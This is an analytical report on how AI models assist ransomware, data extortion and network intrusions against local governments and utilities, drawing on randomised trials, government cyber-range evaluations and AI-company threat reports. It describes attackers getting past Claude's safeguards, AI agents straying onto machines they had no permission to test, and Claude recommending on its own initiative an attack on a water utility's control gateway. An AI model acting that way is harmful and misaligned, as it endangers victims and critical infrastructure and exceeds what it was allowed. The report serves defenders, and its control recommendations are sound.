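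Breaking into computers is harder than phishing. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 157 people that RAND, a research organisation, ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave half the participants access to leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and everyone attempted three chains of attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

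Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Novices gained most on the early questions, which suggests that AI helped people get started more than it helped them finish. The models refused requests from half of the people using them, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups.

That result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available to the public in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had had eight hours, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The agent carried out the work itself,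 whereas AI had mainly given advice in the first trial. No novices took part in the retest, so it leaves open how many beginners would manage to use the agent.

One model also built on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a risk for organisations that don't fully clean up after an attack. A town that restored its files but left the intruder's way in open would be cheaper to attack the second time.

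Competitions suggest that AI may help experienced people more than beginners. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a three-day contest in which 120 AI-assisted teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. The experienced teams gained a lot and the less skilled ones did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so some of the difference may come from the kind of team that chose it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) suggests that skill with AI also matters. People who knew little about hacking competitions but a lot about AI reached competitive scores, while people with moderate hacking experience who were new to AI solved few challenges.

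*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful comparison. It paired 40 people by experience for an authorised hacking test and let one randomly chosen member of each pair use Claude Code with a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each person had eight hours and an identical copy of the target network. The AI users found more genuine weaknesses, covered more machines and were more likely to find weaknesses on the internal network. However, the same agent working alone never gained a foothold on any internal computer, and the best individual score went to someone without AI. AI users also strayed much more often onto machines they had no permission to test. Criminals wouldn't care about permission, but this kind of straying could spread an attack on one office to systems they never meant to touch.

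These findings conflict less than they seem to. People who can spot a model's mistakes gain the most from it while it still makes many, but the operator's skill matters much less once the model can finish a job by itself. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it seldom refused authorised work, and it was not one of the strongest available.

### Models against whole networks

AISI tests how models perform on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, when they work without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company with about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success, in April 2026. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, took over the network in three of ten attempts.

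AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts on the Cooling Tower range, which is built around operational technology and is the closer comparison for a water utility. The version tested in April got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the new models beat that trend. Any trial of human hackers using AI is therefore likely to be out of date by the time it is published.

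On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from Zero Energy, a much harder range. AISI had planted no route into it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design. The models had to take control of the Windows computers in a fictional company's research department. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

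GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even the cheaper attack in the earlier break-even example cost $4,000, so at these prices the AI would be a small part of the total cost. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the successful models not only ran standard tools but also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools.

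AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same help. Criminals can avoid safeguards by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of these four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A run on The Last Ones with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI had tested, cost about $46 but stalled around step 11 of 32. If the same lag holds for Mythos Preview, which was released in April, a downloadable equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat such a large jump.

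### How the test networks compare with a town's

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts. Those omissions would be serious for a bank, but the test may represent a small town hall fairly well, since many small governments also have no security staff and 20 computers is a plausible size for a town hall's network.

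Zero Energy was probably better protected than most towns. It had separate networks for different departments, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on individual machines, but nobody to respond to alerts. Some organisations pay for endpoint detection and response, meaning software and staff that watch individual computers and isolate infected ones. An attack lasting 15 hours would give those staff time to notice it, but neither range tested whether they would.

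Zorz lists other reasons Zero Energy was easier than it should have been. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, and AISI had to switch off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Many towns are probably missing security updates too, as Atlanta was.

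Zero Energy also had no cloud services, real users or old systems. Old systems would probably help an attacker. The effect of cloud email is harder to judge, because an intruder who steals an employee's login can read the mailbox without touching the town's own computers, and a test on local machines doesn't measure how well a model would do that.

The tests also cover different parts of an attack. The phishing trials end with a click or an opinion. On The Last Ones the model starts with access to the network, and on Zero Energy it starts with a connection but no login. None of these experiments follows an attack from the first email to an encrypted server. In Yu and colleagues' test, people did have to get in from outside, and the agent needed human help at that stage. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, which would make the results more relevant to large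 organisations. A better test for a small town would use a network with cloud email, some very old software and an outside contractor who checks the alerts on weekdays.

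## What AI companies report about data theft and extortion

Unlike researchers running experiments, AI companies can sometimes follow a real attack through to the ransom demand, because their servers record what attackers ask Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini to do and what the model does.

### One operator, 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, tracked by the company as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code in a data extortion campaign. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish data stolen with Claude's help, rather than encrypting the victims' files.

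Claude wrote programs that searched for victims by scanning thousands of VPN endpoints (the gateways staff use to connect to an office network remotely) and sorting the results by country and technology. Criminals had long automated this kind of search, so at this stage AI mainly saved the work of writing the programs.

Once inside a network, Claude mapped it, picked out the important servers and collected passwords. It also advised the criminal during the break-in on how to gain more privileges and reach other computers. Free tools could already collect passwords, but someone with experience had to decide where to use the tools and interpret the results. Claude probably made more difference here than in scanning.

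Claude then disguised an existing hacking tool so that Windows' built-in security software wouldn't recognise it, and wrote a new program to do a similar job. When the first disguises failed, it suggested others. A good programmer could have done the same, so how much Claude helped depends on how well this criminal could program, which Anthropic doesn't say.

Claude then helped make sense of the stolen files, which came from victims including a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution. It extracted thousands of personal records, including Social Security numbers, bank details and medical information. An ordinary search program can find Social Security numbers, but it used to take a person to read an unfamiliar organisation's accounts and work out which parts would embarrass it. Doing that for 17 victims would have been a lot of work for a lone criminal.

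Finally, Claude used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. It drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation, selling its data and blackmailing the people named in the files. The ransom notes cited each victim's finances and staff numbers, threatened trouble with regulators and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic says the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, but also that some exceeded $500,000. The lowest demand was about what criminals asked of Baltimore in 2019. An experienced extortionist could have done all this by hand, but more slowly.

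Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a criminal team. The pace of attacks gives this some support. The two men accused of the SamSam attacks allegedly averaged around three victims a month each, while GTG-2002 may have reached 17 in a month. However, the SamSam average includes quiet periods, and encrypting a whole network takes more work than copying files from it. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 17 victims paid.

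Anthropic also doesn't say whether any of the government victims were local. Some may well have been, since cities and counties run many emergency services. One of its examples involves a "government financial institution" with citizen records, which sounds more like a state or national agency, but Anthropic simulated its examples instead of publishing the originals.

### Breaking in through a supplier

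In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described several groups of criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it. Anthropic tracks them together as GTG-50014.

Most of their break-ins began with stolen or exposed logins. One operator used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them with TruffleHog, an existing security tool, for access keys that developers had left in the code. A patient criminal could have run the same search without AI.

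AI mattered more after the operators had logged in. They often gave the model a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and let it explore, write programs and try again until it succeeded. Anthropic says that very often the operators may not have understood the victim's systems themselves. At one business software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another case, they used a single key stolen from a developer to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The SamSam crew was also fast, but working this fast in a system that the attacker doesn't understand is probably new.

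One affiliate seemed to specialise in suppliers. After breaking into a company that rents out software over the internet, it took data belonging to about 200 of that company's customers. It also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. A token is a digital pass issued after someone logs in, so a thief with a valid one can often get in without a password or a second proof of identity. At a second supplier, criminals took data from thousands of customer organisations. Claude helped them understand the supplier's systems and build tools for copying many customers' data at once.

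Local governments rent software for payroll, billing and school records, among other things. A town can install every update on its own computers and still have its residents' data stolen because a supplier was careless. It may also have to rely on the supplier to find out what the thieves took.

In a breach that began in December 2024, criminals used a login to get into PowerSchool, an education software company. According to Halcyon (2026), which sells protection against ransomware, they reached the data of 62 million people across more than 18,000 schools, including custody orders and records of pupils' medication. Criminals went on to extort individual school districts even after a ransom of $2.85 million was paid.

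Breaches on this scale don't require AI, as the MOVEit thefts showed. Anthropic says that criminals were already stealing data for sale and extortion before AI, but argues that AI has made this more extensive and more severe. AI probably saves criminals the most work after the break-in, when someone has to find what is valuable in the data of hundreds of different customers. The $4,000 attempt in the earlier cost example comes to $20 per customer when spread over 200 customers, so even a very small town would be worth including. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the 200 were governments.

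### Qilin and its rivals

Qilin, which claimed the attack on Cleveland's municipal court, is the most active ransomware group in the world, with at least 365 claimed victims in three months, according to *Who Runs the Ransomware Group Qilin?* (Krebs, 2026). It has also claimed attacks on the city of Sugar Land, Texas, and a county government in North Carolina, according to *Researchers warn of Qilin ransomware gang after group hit hundreds of orgs* (The Record, 2025).

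The evidence that the ransomware group Qilin uses AI is limited. *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026* (Takeda, 2026) lists among its main findings that Qilin is using AI to work more efficiently, but elsewhere says only that it "appeared to use AI". Takeda works for Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco. Talos counted seven Qilin attacks in Japan in that period. Even if one affiliate uses AI, the rest of the group may not. The efficiency claim is also modest, since it doesn't mean that AI let Qilin do anything new.

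Qilin's success has other possible explanations. Krebs reports that it pays affiliates at least 80% of each ransom. Investigators judged in Cisco Talos' *Uncovering Qilin attack methods exposed through multiple cases* that attackers had probably used leaked administrator passwords to get into some victims' networks. In *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*, Palmer (2026) reports that both Qilin and its main rival, The Gentlemen, have stolen data in some attacks without encrypting it. Attackers still get into networks in much the same ways, but a researcher at Nord Security told Palmer that skipping encryption is faster and simpler, and probably a big part of why attacks keep increasing.

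Incident responders, the specialists whom victims hire after an attack, have noticed attackers using AI mostly to handle stolen data. Arete (2026), one such company, says that criminal groups appeared to be increasingly using AI to find valuable information for extortion, as GTG-2002 did. Qilin was among the three groups Arete dealt with most in the first half of 2026, but Arete doesn't name it as one of the groups using AI.

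SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes an "AI-driven intrusion ecosystem" run by affiliates of two other groups, INC and The Gentlemen. According to Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026), the security company found seven of the criminals' own servers exposed, holding 8,257 AI messages, stolen logins and 46 builds of encryption software. This is good evidence that affiliates use AI, but the number of messages can't show how much it helped them, because fixing one faulty program can take hundreds of messages.

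Talos researchers collected records of what attackers typed into Claude Code, Gemini and similar tools. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that the attackers' existing skill largely determined what they got out of AI. Beginners made malicious programs that worked but did little, and they struggled to improve them, while experts built far more sophisticated ones. Experienced teams also gained the most from AI in the hacking contest. Most of the attackers in the Talos records got the models to help them despite the safeguards.

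### Replacements and novelties

Some of the reported uses replace things criminals could already buy. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) describes the first time the company's incident responders documented a specific AI tool in a phishing campaign. The attackers used Softr, a service that builds web applications with AI, to make a page that collected people's Microsoft email passwords. An ordinary phishing kit would have included such a page. Anthropic's 2025 report also describes someone with few technical skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. AI may have made that seller's business possible, but the buyers could already have rented ransomware from a group like Phobos.

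A case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) looks more like something new. Criminals planning a mass attack had an exploit for a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular tool for administering computers, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. Google doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. It worked with the software's makers to disclose the flaw, which may have prevented the attack.

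Older automatic tools look mainly for crashes and known kinds of mistakes, so they would probably have missed this flaw, an error of logic that people could find by reading the code. If AI makes such flaws easier to find, offices that rely on multifactor authentication will have to install updates faster. This case remains unusual, and Google found that attackers, like other users, most often use AI for research and troubleshooting.

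OpenAI has reported less that is relevant to ransomware. In October 2025 it said it had seen no evidence of attackers using its models to produce novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams and covert influence operations, but none involves a ransomware group. OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so ransomware groups may use ChatGPT without appearing in its reports.

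### When AI runs part of the attack

The case closest to local government comes from schools in the UK. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu, of the security company Bitdefender, describes an attack in September 2026 by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group. The attacker broke into one school's network and linked it to those of other schools in the same estate, so that an account from one would work in another. Baciu thinks a person chose the tasks and a language model carried out parts of them.

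The main evidence that an AI model wrote the commands is timing. At one point the attacker ran a command, repeated it 41 seconds later, changed one part of it 49 seconds after that, and replaced it with a completely different version after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Across nine such retries, the wait was always between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the attacker changed, while starting a new task took minutes. The commands also contained mistakes typical of a model writing from memory.

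Baciu found nothing new in the attacker's tools, most of which come with Windows. A skilled intruder could have linked the networks before AI, but one wrong detail can make it fail, and Baciu suspects that a model is well suited to such fiddly work. He couldn't examine the attacker's computer, so he can't say which model it was or rule out that a person was copying commands and results back and forth. He notes that schools rarely create new links of this kind, so they could easily set up an alert for them.

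Researchers at Sysdig, another security company, consider an operation called JADEPUFFER the first documented case of an AI agent carrying out a ransomware intrusion by itself once someone had launched it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026). The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then explored the system and collected passwords. It recovered from a failed login and finished its task within 31 seconds, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026). Criminals have long automated attacks, but an ordinary program can only do what its author planned for.

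*Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the ransomware lost the data it had encrypted. A victim who paid would probably have got nothing back. An extortion business can't survive for long if victims learn that paying is pointless. But the loss would be just as bad for a town without backups.

Criminals don't have to build such agents themselves. They have abused ARTEX, a free AI system for testing networks, according to an FBI alert summarised in Arete's *Ransomware Trends Data Insights* (2026). Like Metasploit, ARTEX began as a tool for defenders.

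### What these reports leave out

An AI company sees only its own users, and often only part of what they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers rarely use only one platform and may use different models at different points. No company can monitor a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos records mostly used closed models. But Talos could study only hackers who had carelessly exposed their records online.

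Incident responders, by contrast, can examine the victim's computers but usually not the attacker's, so they have to infer the use of AI from timing and style, as Baciu did. They also see only the victims who call them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's ransomware findings come mainly from clients of its incident-response business, and the group describes them as only a sample. Such samples leave out small towns that rebuild their computers without outside investigators.

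Anthropic admits that the notable cases it publishes aren't typical, so they can't show what share of attacks involve AI. In 2025 the company said its cases probably reflected behaviour across all the leading AI models, but records from Claude alone can't establish that. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* warns that knowledge of how attackers use AI is "severely limited" and comes mainly from AI companies, so it is easy to mistake a few cases for a revolution. Digital IT News' *Securin 2025 Ransomware Report*, a broader review, found that only a small number of campaigns in 2025 relied on AI in ways that were critical to the attack.

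AI companies seldom name victims, so outsiders can rarely check the details. Press coverage adds little confirmation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, for example, takes its figures for stolen tokens from Anthropic. Some claims come from the criminals themselves. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates said they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, and Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

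Anthropic tries to judge uplift by how much faster, wider and deeper AI made an attack. Unlike RAND's trial, this method has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI, so the results are informed estimates.

All of these companies also have something to sell. When Anthropic reports that it stopped a dangerous attack, it advertises its model's power and its own vigilance, although it also has to admit that a criminal used its product. Security companies gain when customers fear new kinds of attack. Findings that don't help sales therefore deserve more weight, such as Baciu's finding that the 3AM attacker used familiar tools. So does evidence that others can check, such as his list of times between commands.

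## A reconstructed case: Mexican agencies and the Monterrey water utility

In one AI-assisted campaign, outside researchers could compare what the AI did with what named victims lost. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and GPT against federal, state and local bodies in Mexico. The attacker left the evidence, including long conversations with Claude, where anyone could find it. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found it while testing new ways to monitor hackers online, according to Claims Journal.

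Gambit announced the campaign in February 2026 but waited until 10 April to publish a technical report, to give the victims more time to respond, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial equipment, to help study the attack on Monterrey's water utility. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) separately analyses files from the attacker's server.

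### Nine victims

Gambit's report names nine victims, and SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) summarises what the attacker took from each.

| Victim | What Gambit says the attacker took or controlled |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records; access to 305 servers |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records, with tens of millions more probably within reach |
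| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records; 3.6 million property owner records |
| Jalisco state | 50,000 patient records; 17,000 records of domestic violence victims; the state's virtual servers |
| Michoacán state | 2.28 million property records; 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords |
| Tamaulipas state | The system that manages staff accounts |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records; thousands of staff logins |
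| Mexico City health department | An email server |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records; 5,000 supplier bid records |

The two largest totals are each well above Mexico's population of about 130 million, so they must count records rather than living people. Gambit Security obscured this in its funding announcement by referring to 195 million "identities". The totals are at least physically plausible, because Gambit and Oasis both put the stolen data at about 150 gigabytes, or roughly 340 bytes for each record in the table, which is enough for a name, an address and a few identity numbers.

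The reported number of victims also varies. Gambit counted ten government bodies and a financial institution in its announcement, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations and the utility. The figure of nine is the easiest to check because it comes with a list of names.

The attacker seems to have wanted identities. One program looked up taxpayers in the tax authority's live systems, and another used the results to forge official tax certificates with real people's details. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Claims Journal that the attacker kept asking Claude where else such identities might be stored, which suggests that the attacker found some victims by chance. A local body with few identity records could become a target simply because it appeared in an AI model's answer.

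### Claude at the keyboard, GPT at the desk

SOCRadar reports that the attacker began preparing in November 2025, with organised project files and prompts written in advance. Oasis dates the first intrusion activity to 27 December. Claude refused some requests both then and later, but the attacker got around its safeguards. About 40 minutes after the first refusal, the attacker was running commands on a tax authority server.

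Claude Code did the hands-on work. It wrote attack programs, ran them, and used the error messages to revise them, at one point editing a script eight times in seven minutes. It also found a way to take full control of a server where the attacker had only limited privileges, and explained systems the attacker didn't understand.

A program collected technical details, including settings and stored passwords, from each of the tax authority's 305 servers and sent them to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, for assessment. The model produced 2,597 reports, which the attacker then gave to Claude, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions*. At 15 minutes per report, a person would have needed about 650 hours to do the same work. A human intruder would have skipped most of it and looked only at the servers that seemed promising. Because GPT-4.1 assessed every server,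 the attacker didn't have to guess which ones those were.

Over the campaign, the attacker's 1,088 prompts led the AI to run 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt, and about 20 prompts a day for seven weeks, so a person was directing the AI throughout. Gambit attributes about 75% of the commands run on victims' systems to Claude. That share counts all commands equally, although one that opens a network matters more than a hundred that list files. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that Gambit also found the attacker broke into several of the victims by hand.

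Accounts of the campaign differ on its largest program. Live Science describes a 17,550-line tool that passed stolen data to ChatGPT. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a 17,000-line toolkit, written entirely by Claude, with 49 modules for tasks such as mapping networks and collecting passwords. These are probably the same program. If so, Claude wrote it, and one of its functions was to send stolen data to ChatGPT.

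They also disagree about how many people were involved. Gambit described "an individual actor" in its funding announcement and a single threat actor in its April report, and Oasis also described a single attacker. Live Science, however, describes a small group. So do daily.dev, which calls them hacktivists, and OODA Loop's *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn’t Breach OT Systems* (2026), both summarising articles in the trade publication Dark Reading. The companies that studied the files favour one person and have the better evidence, but they can't tell from chat logs how many people were typing. Nobody has identified the attacker, and Gambit doesn't suspect a foreign government. The number matters for uplift, because a lone attacker who breaks into nine organisations has had more help from AI than a team of four doing the same.

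### Inside the Monterrey utility

Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey provides water and drainage to the Monterrey metropolitan area. The attacker got into its office network in January 2026, probably through a vulnerable web server or with a stolen login, according to HEAL Security's *Hackers Used Claude AI to Attack on Water and Drainage Utility Systems*.

The attacker then had Claude survey the network. One of the servers Claude found was running vNode, a gateway that links operational technology to office computers. Staff can use such a gateway to monitor and control industrial equipment from an internal web page.

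SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker hadn't asked Claude to look for industrial systems. Claude worked out what the gateway was for, rated it a valuable target because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended attacking it next. Dragos says this happened within hours of the break-in, and that a person mapping the network by hand would normally take much longer.

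The gateway's login page relied on a single password. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation and compiled lists of likely passwords, including factory defaults, combinations based on the utility's name, and passwords stolen earlier from other government bodies. It then ran two rounds of automated guesses. Every guess failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data.

Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any controls or could see how the equipment was running. Even a correct guess might not have let the attacker operate a pump. Some gateways only send readings to the office, while others also carry commands back, so the danger depended on how the utility had set this one up.

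Criminals could still use the stolen procurement and bid records to help commit payment diversion fraud, although nobody has reported this. Oasis also found that the attacker's server held database logins for a regional water and wastewater system. Oasis doesn't identify the system, and a database login normally gives access to records, not control of equipment such as valves.

Dragos calls the break-in to the office network significant, while SOCRadar presents Monterrey as the victim that resisted. Both descriptions fit, since the attacker took several thousand records but tried several ways of spreading further and made little progress. SOCRadar credits up-to-date software, careful handling of passwords and a Windows setting that makes it harder to impersonate one computer to another. The gateway was the weak point in these defences, because an intruder in the office network could reach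 its login page, which was protected by only one password.

### Denials

Three of the nine named victims reject Gambit's account. The electoral institute said it had found no breach or unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco's government said the attack had affected only federal networks, according to Claims Journal. The tax authority didn't immediately comment, but SC Media reports that it also dismissed the breach. (An earlier denial by the tax authority, covered in Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025), was about something else, the alleged sale of 120,000 digital receipts.)

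The evidence is stronger for the theft from the tax administration than for the claims about Jalisco and the electoral institute. Oasis found files that appeared to come from a tax administration's internal systems, so both Oasis and Gambit have reported signs of that theft, though both relied on material the attacker left behind. Oasis lists Mexico City, Michoacán and Tamaulipas among the targets but doesn't name Jalisco or the electoral institute, so the claims about those two rest mainly on Gambit's account.

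Jalisco's denial is the hardest to reconcile with Gambit's findings. Gambit says the attacker controlled 37 of the state's 38 database servers and installed hidden software across 20 state agencies. An independent examination of the servers could settle these claims. The electoral institute's statement is easier to reconcile with Gambit's findings, because an organisation can lose 13,800 records without noticing.

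Official denials in Mexico have been wrong before. In 2024 the state of Oaxaca denied that hackers had taken police data, and one of the hackers responded by putting the group's image on the state government's website, where it stayed for hours, according to the security company CloudSEK. But Gambit had a reason to play up its discovery, since it announced $61 million in funding on the same day.

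The AI companies' responses support Gambit's claim that the attacker misused their tools. Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, and it acknowledged that the attacker had got past Claude's safeguards. Because this admission is embarrassing for the company, it is good evidence that the misuse took place, though not of how much data the attacker stole. OpenAI also banned accounts, but said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with 2,597 reports on a tax authority's servers. OpenAI may have been describing only the requests it recognised as harmful, since a request to summarise a server's settings can look like ordinary office work.

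### How much did AI add?

Dragos examined more than 350 of the attacker's files, mostly programs written by AI. Its analysts found nothing new in the techniques but were impressed by the pace. They estimate that Claude did days or weeks of tool-building in hours, and they describe a program for controlling hacked computers that went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Like Anthropic's judgements of uplift, these are estimates made without a comparison group.

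Other Mexican break-ins provide a rough baseline. CloudSEK lists 11 attacks in 2024 that a group called Mexican Mafia carried out or claimed. In one, the group published login details for 162,439 users of Mexico City's court system, and its leader boasted that breaking in took 10 to 15 minutes because the systems were old and unpatched. A different group, Chronus, released data from at least 20 public institutions on 30 December 2025, three days after the AI-assisted campaign began, according to Riviera Maya News' *Massive 2026 Hack in Mexico*. TV Azteca reported that Mexico's digital agency attributed part of a large leak of government data to misuse of valid passwords, and that obsolete systems, some over 20 years old, also contributed. CloudSEK and these news reports don't attribute any of the thefts to AI.

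So an attacker could break into many Mexican public bodies without AI. AI probably made more difference once the attacker was inside, as it did for the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. An intruder who knows where a database is can copy it quickly, but understanding 305 unfamiliar servers takes a lot of work, and GPT did most of it.

Claude's help was narrower at Monterrey. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied enough to identify the gateway and plan an attempt on it. But a curious person could have learned what the gateway was by searching for its name online. Claude's main contribution was noticing the gateway among everything else on the network when the attacker wasn't looking for it.

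Dragos thinks this matters because far more attackers break into office networks than go after industrial equipment. If AI keeps directing the larger group towards pumps and valves, utilities will face more attempts to break into the systems that control them. WaterISAC, the US water industry's security body, agrees in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that the pool of attackers is growing, but adds that such attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated.

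An attacker who finds a gateway may not want to use it, however. This one gave up after two rounds of guesses and returned to personal data, which was presumably worth more to someone forging tax certificates. A thief gains nothing by stopping a pump unless the utility will pay to have it restarted. Claude's advice would be more dangerous if it went to an extortionist, or to one of the state-linked groups that already attack water systems for political reasons.

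Dragos also concluded that current AI models gave attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. That was a reasonable conclusion from the January 2026 attack, but it may not hold for newer models such as Mythos Preview, which later succeeded on AISI's Cooling Tower range.

### Which controls would have stopped which steps

Gambit concluded that standard security measures could have dealt with all the weaknesses the attacker used, according to Portnox, a company that sells some of those measures. The measures would have worked at different points in the attack.

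The attacker had exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities. Prompt updates would have closed most of these routes in, and agencies could have taken systems too old to update off the public internet. Oasis found that some login pages also allowed unlimited password guesses. Locking accounts after a few failed attempts or requiring multifactor authentication would have made guessing far less useful.

Once inside the tax authority, the attacker moved between servers with little to stop them. Dividing the network into separate parts would have confined the attacker to one of them. Throughout the campaign, the attacker also exploited poorly protected passwords, using those left in settings files to open cloud databases and those recovered from one server to get into neighbouring ones. Giving each system its own password would have limited the damage from each stolen password to a single system.

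According to Gambit, control of the management consoles in Jalisco gave control of nearly every database server. Restricting those consoles to a few dedicated computers and requiring a second proof of identity would have made this much harder. Endpoint detection and response might also have caught the hidden software before it spread to 20 agencies.

At Monterrey, the gateway's password was strong enough to withstand the intruder's guesses. Blocking ordinary office computers from reaching the gateway would have prevented the attempt. An alert on repeated failed logins would have revealed the intruder while there was still data to protect.

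An update or a blocked connection works as well against an attacker who moves in minutes as against one who takes weeks, but an alert helps only if someone reads it in time. Claude found the gateway within hours. Dragos argues that prevention alone will become less effective and that utilities also need to monitor their industrial networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, but its argument is reasonable for a utility the size of Monterrey's. A small water district with nobody on duty at night would do better to change its default passwords and separate its gateway first.

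### One case, or two?

The Mexican campaign shows that someone can use ordinary commercial AI to work through several governments' networks and find the way to a water utility's gateway. We can't infer from it how common such attacks are, because Gambit, like Talos, could study only attackers careless enough to expose their records.

A later set of intrusions may be the work of the same people. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attackers who used AI against a transport organisation, federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, with activity continuing into June 2026. One of the internet addresses that Unit 42 lists belongs to the server that Oasis had studied. If the same people ran both campaigns, the later one shows that they persisted rather than that other attackers are adopting their method.

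CloudSEK examined another server used in those later intrusions and attributed them to Mexican Mafia with medium confidence. If that is right, the attacker is an existing group that was breaking into public bodies in 2024 and has since started using AI. CloudSEK considered the group disciplined and well resourced, but Unit 42 saw the attackers repeatedly fail to copy a file of passwords. It also noted that they had left their AI chat interface open to the internet, which it took as a sign of inexperience. Both companies could be right if AI was writing capable tools for people who still made basic mistakes.

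## State-linked hackers and local targets

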